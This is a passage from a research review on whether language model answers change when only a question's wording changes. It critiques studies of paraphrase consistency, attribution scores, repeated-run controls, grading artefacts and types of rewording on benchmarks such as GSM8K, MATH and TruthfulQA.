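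Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the highest-scoring words are the ones a model relies on. They kept the top-scoring 20% of the tokens in a text, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original preference remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. A useful scoring method should beat the random selections well over half the time.

Across seven models, four English datasets and two kinds of score (gradients and attention), the scores did worse than random selection in 18 of 56 cases. Gradients accounted for 14 of those 18, half of all the gradient cases. Gradient scores were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence. One of the models was GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that Wu and colleagues used. Its gradient scores beat random selection on only one of the four datasets, short film-review excerpts,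 where they did better 56% of the time.

The quality of the scores also depended on the prompt. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2's gradient scores beat random selection 15% of the time with one phrasing of the instructions and 69% with another. So neither a changed score nor a steady one across wordings or kinds of prompt is enough to tell whether the model's use of a word has changed, because the score's accuracy as a measure of that use may have changed too.

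Basu and Chakraborty also found that scores that more closely matched people's choice of important words were no more accurate about the model. People chose the relevant tokens in the 2023 experiment by reading the questions, so the list may have left out words that the models relied on.

On the same task about pairs of sentences, however, gradient scores for Llama 3.1 8B beat random selection 97% of the time. The test is imperfect, because deleting most of a text leaves input unlike what the model normally reads. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words instead of deleting them, one of their attention results fell from 86% to 43%. The test also did not include contrastive scores, which Yin and Neubig had found more reliable on small models. Gradient scores can be informative, but researchers need to check them for the particular model and prompt.

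### An experiment that would answer the objections

A better experiment would start with an open-weight model that can do the task and whose accuracy improves when it reasons. Garcia recommends also testing the model on the question alone, to see how much the reasoning adds. Each question would have perhaps ten rewordings, all with the same exemplars. The researchers would compute each relevant word's share of the scores for each rewording, then calculate how much that share varied across the rewordings, using the coefficient of variation. For each question, they would compare the coefficients with and without reasoning. For the contrastive scores, they would choose a wrong answer in advance as the foil, so that they could include correct answers too. They would also delete or replace some of the words to test whether the scores predicted the effect on the answer.

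Swapping the reasoning between wordings is also essential. The researchers would have the model reason about both versions of a question, then give it each version with each piece of reasoning and record the logit for "no" minus the logit for "yes". In the invented figures below, a negative number means the model answers yes.

| | Reasoning written for the original | Reasoning written for the rewording |
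|---|---|---|
| Original question | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Reworded question | 2.8 | −2.0 |

Changing only the question lowers the preference by 0.2, and changing only the reasoning lowers it by 4.5. Changing both lowers it by 5.0, slightly more than the two separate effects combined, and flips the answer. Gradient scores could easily look steady here, because the new wording has little direct effect and lowers the preference almost entirely through the reasoning.

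Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly separated the direct and indirect effects of hints instead of rewordings. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They found that reasoning which never mentioned the hint could still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. Two pieces of reasoning that look equally sound to a reader may therefore push a model towards different answers, and only a swap would reveal it.

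When swapping reasoning, the researchers should cut it off before it states the answer, or they will mostly measure how often the model copies that answer. As a baseline, they should also swap reasoning between separate runs on the same wording, because a model that samples its words at random will write different steps even when the question has not changed. Only an effect larger than that baseline would be due to the rewording.

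The hypothesis would gain support if the words' shares of the gradient score varied less when the model reasoned first, and if swapping the reasoning made little difference to the answer. If the shares were steady but the swap often changed the answer, chain-of-thought would only have moved the sensitivity to wording to the earlier stage where the model writes its steps.

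## How often answers change when only the wording changes

The 2023 experiment did not settle claim (a). Answer consistency can be measured without gradients or open weights, by asking each question in several wordings and comparing the answers. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, mostly with models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, so their results show how much instability reasoning could remove.

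### Building a set of rewordings

Faghih and colleagues took factual questions from the benchmarks SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. They produced the rewordings in three steps.

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question several times. Some of its instructions included a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, and others asked for a tone, such as casual or polite.
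2. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared too many words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the remaining rewordings kept the meaning, and a smaller model, BART, tested entailment in both directions (with a threshold of 0.75).

For the second step, they calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of words the two texts share}}{\text{number of words in the shorter text}}$$

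and kept only rewordings that scored below 0.8. "Maybelle flips the coin, but Shalonda does not" has eight words and shares seven of them with the original pair of sentences. Its overlap is 0.875, so this filter would have removed it. It would also have removed the Melanie problem as Wu and colleagues reworded it, because moving "in 10 years" to the end of a sentence leaves every word in place. The newer results therefore concern larger changes of wording than many of those in the 2023 experiment.

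In the third step, GPT-4.1-mini checked its own output. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K rewordings, human annotators' agreement with the verdicts on them rose from 92% to about 98%. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, and human annotators agreed with them on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.

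### Turning the answers into scores

Once a model has answered every wording, its results can be put in a table. In this invented example, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |

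Write $y_{ij}$ for the result on question $i$ in wording $j$, with $j = 0$ for the original. There are $N$ questions, and question $i$ has $m_i$ wordings. Four kinds of accuracy follow:

$$\text{original} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_{i0} \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j y_{ij}$$

$$\text{any-wording} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j y_{ij} \qquad \text{all-wordings} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j y_{ij}$$

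Original accuracy is the score that a benchmark normally gives, which here is two out of three, or 67%. Average accuracy counts every cell, and 10 of the 15 are right, which is also 67%. Any-wording accuracy gives credit for a question if the model gets at least one wording right, as it does for all three (100%). All-wordings accuracy gives credit only if the model gets every wording right, as it does only for A (33%).

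The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original result differs from the majority result. B and C both differ, so the rate is 67%. Original and average accuracy are still equal because B's change from right to wrong offsets C's change from wrong to right.

A question has conflicting results if it has at least one right and one wrong answer. The share of such questions is also 67% here, but the two measures can differ. If the model had missed one wording of A, A would have had conflicting results, but its majority would still have matched the original.

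The share of questions with conflicting results depends on how many wordings the researchers try. Suppose a model gets each wording right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will have conflicting results on about 26% of questions with six wordings and 37% with nine, even though the model is equally stable in both cases. Adding wordings can also only raise any-wording accuracy and lower all-wordings accuracy. Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two wordings picked at random get different results, largely avoids this problem. For question B it is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48.

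### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Average accuracy was usually less than five points from original accuracy and never more than 7.3. Results on individual questions changed far more, with a mismatch rate of up to 23% and conflicting results on up to 47% of questions. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority, but its mismatch rate was 23%.

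Some of these headline figures include questions that a model did not answer correctly in any wording. On the two factual benchmarks, a response could be right, wrong or "not attempted", and a switch between any two of these counted as a conflict. Qwen3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of them right, so nearly all of its switching must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

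The maths results are easier to interpret because each answer was either right or wrong. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K. The percentages in the fourth and fifth rows are shares of all questions, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 94.0% | 62.7% |
| Average accuracy | 89.7% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority result | 93.6% | 60.3% |
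| Right in the original, wrong by majority | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Wrong in the original, right by majority | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Mismatch rate | 3.1% | 17.7% |
| Any-wording accuracy | 96.5% | 87.1% |
| Pairwise disagreement, right or wrong | 8% | 23% |
| Pairwise disagreement, exact number | 10% | 42% |

The two models differed in their sensitivity to wording, even though rewording lowered their average accuracy by almost the same amount, 4.3 and 4.4 points. Qwen3 0.6B changed its result on nearly six times as many questions as the other model. Its result went from right to wrong on 10.0% of the questions and from wrong to right on 7.7%, so its majority accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

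The bottom row, which compares the exact numbers given as answers, is the closest to claim (a). If a model answers 12 to one wording and 15 to another, and the correct answer is 13, a right-or-wrong score marks both answers wrong and doesn't register the change. Comparing exact numbers nearly doubles the measured disagreement for Qwen3 0.6B but makes little difference for GPT-4.1, which is seldom wrong.

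The published figures for conflicts on GSM8K are inconsistent. The main results give 15% for GPT-4.1 and 47.5% for Qwen3 0.6B, but the more detailed results imply 26.5% and 65%. All-wordings accuracy for GPT-4.1 also appears as both 70.0% and 87.2%. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the share of conflicts must equal any-wording accuracy minus all-wordings accuracy. The 70.0% figure matches the detailed results, since 96.5 − 70.0 = 26.5, and the same calculation supports the larger figure for Qwen3 0.6B. The true share of conflicts on GSM8K is therefore probably higher than the main results suggest.

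Flawed rewordings, by contrast, can make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, even though their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. A rewording that omits a number or makes a condition unclear would cause strong and weak models alike to answer wrongly, and the human annotators had objected to some of the GSM8K pairs. Memorisation could also contribute, since a model that had seen the original problem in training would do better on that exact text. Faghih and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains everything, because models also got many questions right only after rewording.

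The stricter check with GPT-5 gives some idea of how much the flaws mattered. It reduced the mismatch rate from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the rate for Qwen3 0.6B rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The researchers concluded that their findings did not depend on the strictness of the check. That is fair for the weaker models, but the stricter check removed between a third and a half of the mismatches for the strongest ones. The exact share is uncertain because the numbers are small (about ten questions for GPT-4.1).

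### Multiple-choice tests and newer models

An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), used more models and simpler questions. It gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five rewordings by GPT-4o mini, with the same four options in the same order. Across the six wordings, the models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and chose all four options for fewer than 1%.

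This figure cannot be compared directly with a mismatch rate of 3% or a conflict rate of 47%. Lunardi and colleagues counted a move from one wrong option to another as a change, which a right-or-wrong score would miss. But a model choosing among four options has fewer ways to change its answer than one that writes out a number. The study also did not filter out rewordings that changed the meaning. The researchers pointed out that the models averaged 54% on both the first and the last rewording of each question, but the averages would also match if all the rewordings were equally flawed. They left manual checks to future work.

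The HellaSwag benchmark is a particular concern because each question gives the start of a passage and asks which of four continuations comes next. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". If it completed an unfinished passage, it may have added an ending that changed which continuation fitted.

Lunardi and colleagues also found that consistency and accuracy do not always go together. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79), but among smaller models the relationship was reversed (−0.51). Falcon 7B, EuroLLM 1.7B and two sizes of BLOOM matched one another's accuracy to two decimal places on every benchmark, always scoring between 22% and 27%. Presumably each picked the same option number whatever the question said, which would partly explain the reversal.

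Equal averages can also come from near-random guessing. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested seven models on classifying causal claims in medical abstracts, including GPT-J, the main model in the 2023 experiment. GPT-J classified 16.9% of the original sentences and 17.7% of the rewordings correctly. Its probabilities were spread almost evenly over the options, so the similar scores are not evidence that it processed both versions the same way.

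Results for newer models are mixed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used GPT-4o to reword questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways and compared the original score with the lowest of the three reworded scores. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, but GPT-5, with reasoning set to minimal, lost 5.7. Several open-weight models lost less than one point. The researchers warn that questions rewritten by a language model may be easier for other models, because rewriting makes the language more standard. These figures are changes in total scores, so they are a poor measure of how many individual answers changed.

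Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that rewording questions had no reliable effect on the answers of four recent models. The questions were small dilemmas about what to deal with first. In one, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers tested how often a model would move the dog first, although the painting was in more danger. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the 285 prompts, and two other models approved 262 of the rewordings.

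DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the person or animal in 14.7% of its responses to the original prompts and 11.7% of its responses to the rewordings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6.3 to +0.3 points. All eight intervals, two for each model, included zero, but some were very wide. For Jev 1.13, which selects an option instead of writing text, the interval ran from −22 to +10 points, so even a large shift could have gone undetected. Li and colleagues also compared overall rates, which can stay the same when individual choices change, and their questions had no correct answer.

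The October follow-up by Faghih and colleagues did compare answers to different wordings of the same question, in more than twenty models. The median model gave both right and wrong answers to 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, 37% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 20% to 24% on the maths problems. Such conflicts were common even though the rewordings had passed stricter checks than those in the July study. Most of the models were older or smaller than the best ones now available.

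### Running the same wording again

A changed answer is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if the model would have repeated its first answer when given the same text. Running each wording several times tests this. Many studies skip this control because they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical.

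In practice they sometimes differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. These differences rarely matter, but if two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny error can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that token may then be different.

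In their follow-up, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer the same wording repeatedly, always taking the most likely token. Correctness differed between two runs in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Between two wordings, it differed in up to 16.4% of cases. They repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.7, with seven wordings of each question and five runs of each wording. Correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

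On TruthfulQA, two runs of Qwen3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. Rewording therefore increased disagreement, but more than a third of the 17.2% would have occurred without it. When a model had five attempts at a question, using five wordings instead of repeating one raised its chance of getting at least one right by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered its chance of getting all five right by up to 11 points.

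These results cast some doubt on the smallest figures from July. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 3.1% on GSM8K is within the range that repeated runs of a single wording can produce, while Qwen3 0.6B's 17.7% is well above it. The two measures differ, since one compares a result with a majority and the other compares two runs, and GPT-4.1 was not in the repeat-run experiment. Still, a few per cent of mismatches is too little to attribute to wording without a control.

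In other tasks, too, rewording had a larger effect than repetition. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction, reports a standard deviation of 0.09 when a model scored the same instruction ten times and 0.52 when the instruction was reworded. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering, accuracy fell when people rewrote the questions but varied much less between three runs of the same test.

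A model's answers can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. Li and colleagues ran each of their dilemma prompts four times without changing the wording. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a temperature of 1, made conflicting choices on 35% of the prompts, and MiniMax M3 did so on 75%. If each prompt had been run only once in each of two wordings, much of this variation would have looked like sensitivity to wording.

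In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated 500 maths questions nine times within a conversation, and the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. This result is a limited control for how often rewording changes answers, because answers can change while accuracy stays stable. The model could also see its earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

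Romanou and colleagues dealt with the missing control by stating what their figure could and could not separate. They split the variance of a model's results into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to changes within questions:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

In the invented table above, the model gets 100%, 40% and 60% of the wordings right on A, B and C. If $p$ is the share right on a question, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the three questions, which gives (0 + 0.24 + 0.24)/3 = 0.16. The total variance is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222, so variation within questions accounts for 72% of it. In the actual experiment, it accounted for about half in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The altered prompts included typos and stray punctuation as well as rewordings, and the researchers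 ran each one only once. Some of the variation within questions may be random, so they treat their estimate as an upper limit.

### Errors in reading and grading answers

An answer can also appear to change because of how a program extracts it. Suppose a model answers one wording of the twins problem with "He is 13" and another with "He is 13, because the ages add up to 44". A program that takes the last number in each response will record 13 and 44. The test then counts a wrong answer and a conflict, even though the model gave the same answer both times.

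In the follow-up study, Faghih and colleagues cite two papers that try to remove such artefacts of phrasing from scoring: *Flaw or Artifact?* by Hua and colleagues (2025) and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by Janeiro and colleagues (2026). To the extent that scoring causes the changes, better scoring would make models look steadier without changing the models.

Multiple-choice tests have their own version of this problem. Lunardi and colleagues told each model to reply with an option number and recorded its most likely first token. This works when a model follows the instruction, but if it would have begun with a sentence instead, the first token may not reflect the option it would have ended up choosing.

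Free-form factual answers need a judge, usually another language model. Faghih and colleagues used four judges and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both GPT models. This reduces random grading errors but appears to remove many questions. The results cover 405 of the 511 initial TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1 and 343 for Qwen3 0.6B. Answers that judges disagree about may well be vague or hedged, and a model that gives such answers may be especially likely to change them when the question is reworded. Removing these questions could therefore make a model look more stable than it is. Each model's score is also based on a somewhat different set of questions.

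Some models' responses can be much harder to label than others. Li and colleagues used two models as judges to label the action chosen in each response. The judges agreed on 99.3% of responses from models accessed over the internet, but on only 84.1% of those from the Qwen3.5 models. A third judge, and sometimes a fourth or a person, settled the disagreements, and a manual check of 100 final labels found no errors. With a single judge, the uncertainty for the Qwen models could have been as large as many of the rewording effects described here.

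### Letting the model reword the question first

If a model answers a question correctly in some wordings but not in others, it might do better by considering several wordings at once. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA. Each model wrote several rewordings of the question, then considered them together to give one answer. Accuracy rose for six of the seven models, and the researchers described the method as a way to recover knowledge that a model has but does not reliably use.

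The full results are less encouraging. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with ordinary prompting to the result with self-paraphrasing, and the last column gives correct answers as a share of the questions the model attempted.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 51.3 → 19.4% | 19 → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 10.6 → 8.0% | 44 → 45% |
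| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 53.6 → 62.7% | 45 → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8% | 39.2 → 54.0% | 56.7 → 40.2% | 9 → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0% | 3.7 → 10.8% | 95.3 → 87.2% | 21 → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1% | 2.4 → 21.8% | 97.2 → 77.1% | 17 → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 49.0 → 19.7% | 5 → 5% |

GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose by 3.1 points, and its share of wrong answers rose by 28.7. It mostly stopped declining to answer, and about nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. The same happened with Qwen3 8B. A model that guesses more often will get more questions right even if it has recovered nothing, and someone who relied on its answers would be worse off. The self-paraphrasing prompt told the models to say so if they did not know, so a lack of permission to decline does not explain the change.

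GPT-4.1's results support the method best, with 2.4 points more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Unlike most of the models, GPT-4o declined more often and gave fewer right answers, but a larger share of its attempts was correct. To separate recovered knowledge from guessing, the researchers could have added a condition that only encouraged the models to answer, or compared the two methods at the same rate of attempts.

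The experiment also did not test whether self-paraphrasing makes answers steadier. Each model received one version of each question, and the researchers counted right answers. To test claim (a), they would have had to start from several wordings of the same question, let the model write its own rewordings of each, and check whether the final answers agreed more often than without the model's rewordings.

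## Which kinds of rewording change answers

A mismatch rate combines all the rewordings of a question, so it does not show whether a synonym, a reordered sentence or a change of tone altered the model's answer. Researchers have tried to measure these effects separately, first with instructions and later with maths problems. In the maths experiments, the largest losses in performance came from changes that kept a problem's answer but altered its meaning. Rewordings that stayed closer to the original meaning had small and irregular effects.

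### One problem in many versions

The table shows altered versions of one problem: "A shop has 12 lamps. It sells 5 of them. How many lamps are left?" The answer is 7.

| What changes | New version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A single word | A shop has 12 lamps. It sells 5 of them. How many lamps remain? | Meaning and answer |
| Sentence structure | After a shop with 12 lamps sells 5 of them, how many lamps are left? | Meaning and answer |
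| Order of information | How many lamps are left when a shop has 12 lamps and sells 5 of them? | Meaning and answer |
| Style | So there's this shop with 12 lamps, and it sells 5 of them. How many lamps are left? | Meaning and answer |
| Word form (tense) | A shop had 12 lamps. It sold 5 of them. How many lamps were left? | Answer only |
| Objects | A shop has 12 chairs. It sells 5 of them. How many chairs are left? | Answer only |
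| Metaphor | A tree has 12 leaves, and the wind takes 5 of them. How many leaves are left? | Answer only |
| Added hint | A shop has 12 lamps. It sells 5 of them. Subtract 5 from 12. How many lamps are left? | Answer only |
| Added detail | A shop has 12 lamps, 3 of them blue. It sells 5 of them. How many lamps are left? | Answer only |
| Numbers | A shop has 14 lamps. It sells 5 of them. How many lamps are left? | Neither |

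Only the first four are rewordings in the strict sense that claim (a) requires. The next five each state a slightly different problem, though a reliable model should also answer 7 to them.

Whether a rewording preserves meaning depends on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, accepts "I am going" and "I go" as equivalent in many contexts, but usually not "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party". "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was a nightclub rather than, say, a sports club. Changing the tense doesn't affect the arithmetic in the lamp problem, but it could change the answer to a problem about someone's age ten years from now.

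### Reworded instructions on 120 tasks

The broadest comparison of rewording types is *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024). It used 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarisation and question answering, with 200 examples each. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 rewrote each task's instruction in 26 ways, and five open-weight models of 7 to 104 billion parameters did the tasks with every version. The researchers changed only the instruction, for instance "Your task is to generate a headline (title) for this article", and left the article itself unchanged. Their results therefore concern the wording of task instructions and may not hold for the wording of a question.

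Each output's score was its overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Changes of word form, such as a different tense or an added "must", led to higher scores than changes of syntax in 21 of the 24 task families. In question answering, changes of word form raised the average score by 10.3%, compared with 1.8% for changes of syntax.

That ranking is shaky. When Wahle and colleagues compared median gains over all tasks, vocabulary changes came first (1.26%) and syntax changes second (1.19%), ahead of changes of word form. On commonsense classification, changes of word form raised the scores of three of the five models by 3.6% to 10.4%, while the other five groups of changes altered the scores for those models by 0.0%. It is hard to see why changing word forms would help when changing words, syntax and punctuation made no difference.

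The study's larger gains for whole models, such as 13.4% for Gemma 7B, count only the rewordings that beat the original. In one published example, where Llama 3 8B summarised a cat food review, the original instruction scored 0.33. Nine of the 26 rewordings did better, two did equally well and 15 scored zero. The study takes the median of the nine, 0.67, as the potential, which is what a user could expect if they could discard every rewording that didn't help. Over all rewordings, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%.

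The same example shows why repeated runs matter. The "identity" type, one of the 26, should leave the instruction unchanged, yet it scored 0 while the original scored 0.33. Either the model's random choice of words caused the difference, or the rewriting model had changed the instruction. Another type, "non-paraphrase", is not meant to keep the meaning.

Some of the successful rewordings added information. Asking for a "concise" headline raised the headline instruction's score from 0.60 to 0.78. In another case, "Determine how people feel about this text" did worse than a version that listed the permitted answers, "positive, negative, or neutral". A person would also do better with the version that has the list.

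### Whether the rewordings had the right labels

Comparing types of rewording requires rewordings that match their stated type. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could produce them by asking it to apply ten types of change to single sentences. It produced 500 sentence pairs, 50 for each type, and 15 people judged whether it had made the requested change.

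In Meier and colleagues' study, the model succeeded in 82% of attempts to change word order and 78% of attempts to replace a word with a synonym, but only 38% of attempts to change how clauses nest inside one another. Faghih and colleagues cite this study as evidence that deeper syntactic paraphrases are hard for models. They are hard for models to write, but Meier and colleagues did not test whether models answer them less accurately.

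Their results weaken the 120-task comparison. GPT-3.5 made the requested change in 69% of cases when it reasoned first, but a fine-tuned version did so in only 50%. Wahle and colleagues had produced their rewordings with a model fine-tuned in the same way. The most common error was making a different kind of change, often to individual words, so some instructions labelled as syntax changes may have had new vocabulary instead. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect the broad trends to hold.

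### Twelve versions of a maths problem

In *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2025) later reworded the questions themselves, using GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark in 12 ways. Llama 3.1 8B then tried each version three times, with instructions to solve it step by step. The paper reports results separately for seven subjects. The table combines them, weighted by the number of problems in each.

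| Version of the problem | Right answers | Difference from original (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.4% | |
| Broken down into steps | 30.1% | +2.7 |
| More formal or informal | 26.5% | −0.9 |
| Sentences reordered | 26.3% | −1.1 |
| Shortened | 25.9% | −1.5 |
| New sentence structure | 25.7% | −1.7 |
| Sentences split | 24.7% | −2.7 |
| Mathematical expressions rewritten | 24.6% | −2.8 |
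| Sentences merged | 24.1% | −3.3 |
| Variables renamed | 23.7% | −3.7 |
| New setting | 23.5% | −3.9 |
| New objects | 20.8% | −6.6 |
| Metaphor | 13.1% | −14.3 |

Changes of style, order and structure each lowered the model's score by less than two points. With 500 problems, any one of those differences could be chance, but 11 of the 12 versions did worse than the original, which suggests that not all of them are. New objects and metaphors, which keep only the answer, lowered the score much more. A typical metaphor turned a problem about diluting acid into one about a pot of soup that is 30% spice.

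The step-by-step rewording, the only type that helped, also supplied a plan for the solution. In Han and colleagues' example, the acid problem becomes "Calculate how much acid is in 30 ounces at 30%", followed by instructions to set up an equation and solve it. But this version leaves out the target concentration of 20%, so the problem can't be solved as reworded.

That may explain why stronger models did not benefit. In a separate comparison, each model saw one rewording instead of the original question, presumably of the step-by-step type, which the researchers ranked first. On the MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.4% to 42.8%, while Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77.2% to 73.2% and GPT-4o from 67.1% to 64.7%. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the pattern reversed for Llama, which fell by 3.9 points, and GPT-4o, which rose by 3.5. No type of rewording is easier or harder for models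 in general.

The type of rewording also mattered little when Llama received the original problem together with five rewordings. It solved 43.8% of the MATH problems both with the five types that had done best on average and with five types chosen at random.

Llama's accuracy on the original problems is 35.4% in this second comparison but 27.4% in the results by subject. This unexplained eight-point gap is larger than every effect in the table except that of metaphor. Differences within the table should still be meaningful if all the versions were tested under the same conditions. However, they are changes in total accuracy and do not show how many individual answers changed.

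### Sentence patterns as cues

A model could be sensitive to structure because it has learned to link sentence patterns with topics. If most questions of the form "Where is X located?" in its training data are about geography, the pattern alone may lead it to name a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

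To test the idea under control, they created the link themselves.

1. They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia and sorted them into 17 kinds, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work.
2. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. A fact about a country always took a form like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".
3. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on about 21,600 such sentences.
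4. They tested whether the models could still complete the facts after changes to the words, the pattern or both.

| Share of facts completed correctly | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording used in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same meaning, different structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Wording learned for another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

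Replacing words with their opposites hardly affected accuracy, but using a pattern from another kind of fact lowered it by 41 to 54 points. The models had learned to rely on the pattern and made little use of the words' meanings. The pattern alone was not enough to maintain accuracy, though, which fell to between 13% and 24% when the words were replaced with random ones of the right part of speech.

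The design made this outcome likely. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences vague so that phrases like "is located in" would not reveal the kind of fact. Paris has a "fundamental association" with many things besides France, so the pattern was the only sign of which one the sentence was about, and a sensible reader would have used it too. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link and that it can override word meanings, but not how much they depend on one when the words are informative.

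The third row is the most relevant to ordinary rewording. Changing the structure while keeping the meaning lowered the smallest model's score by 40 points, the middle one's by 17 and the largest one's by 10. Larger models handled a new structure better, even after training on only one.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models. On a task of judging the mood of tweets, they sorted instruction patterns by whether the model had succeeded with them, then replaced words with synonyms. GPT-4o got 69% right with patterns that had worked before and 36% with the others. Anything that made the first group easier would produce such a gap, so it is weak evidence for a link between patterns and subjects. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on the relevant data. They did not test models trained to reason.

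### Changed numbers and added details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) mostly made changes other than rewordings, though discussions of rewording often cite the paper. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models with chain-of-thought prompting.

Changing the numbers in a question lowered accuracy more than changing the names. A new number changes the correct answer, so claim (a) does not apply, and it can also make the arithmetic harder. The researchers also added details that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This tests whether a model can ignore information, which is a different skill from recognising the same information in other words.

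Accuracy also varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce differences this large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving any problem, whatever its names and numbers, its best and worst results over 50 sets of 100 would differ by about 18 points. The spread is therefore little evidence of anything except that these models made mistakes, though Mirzadeh and colleagues take it as a sign of fragile reasoning.

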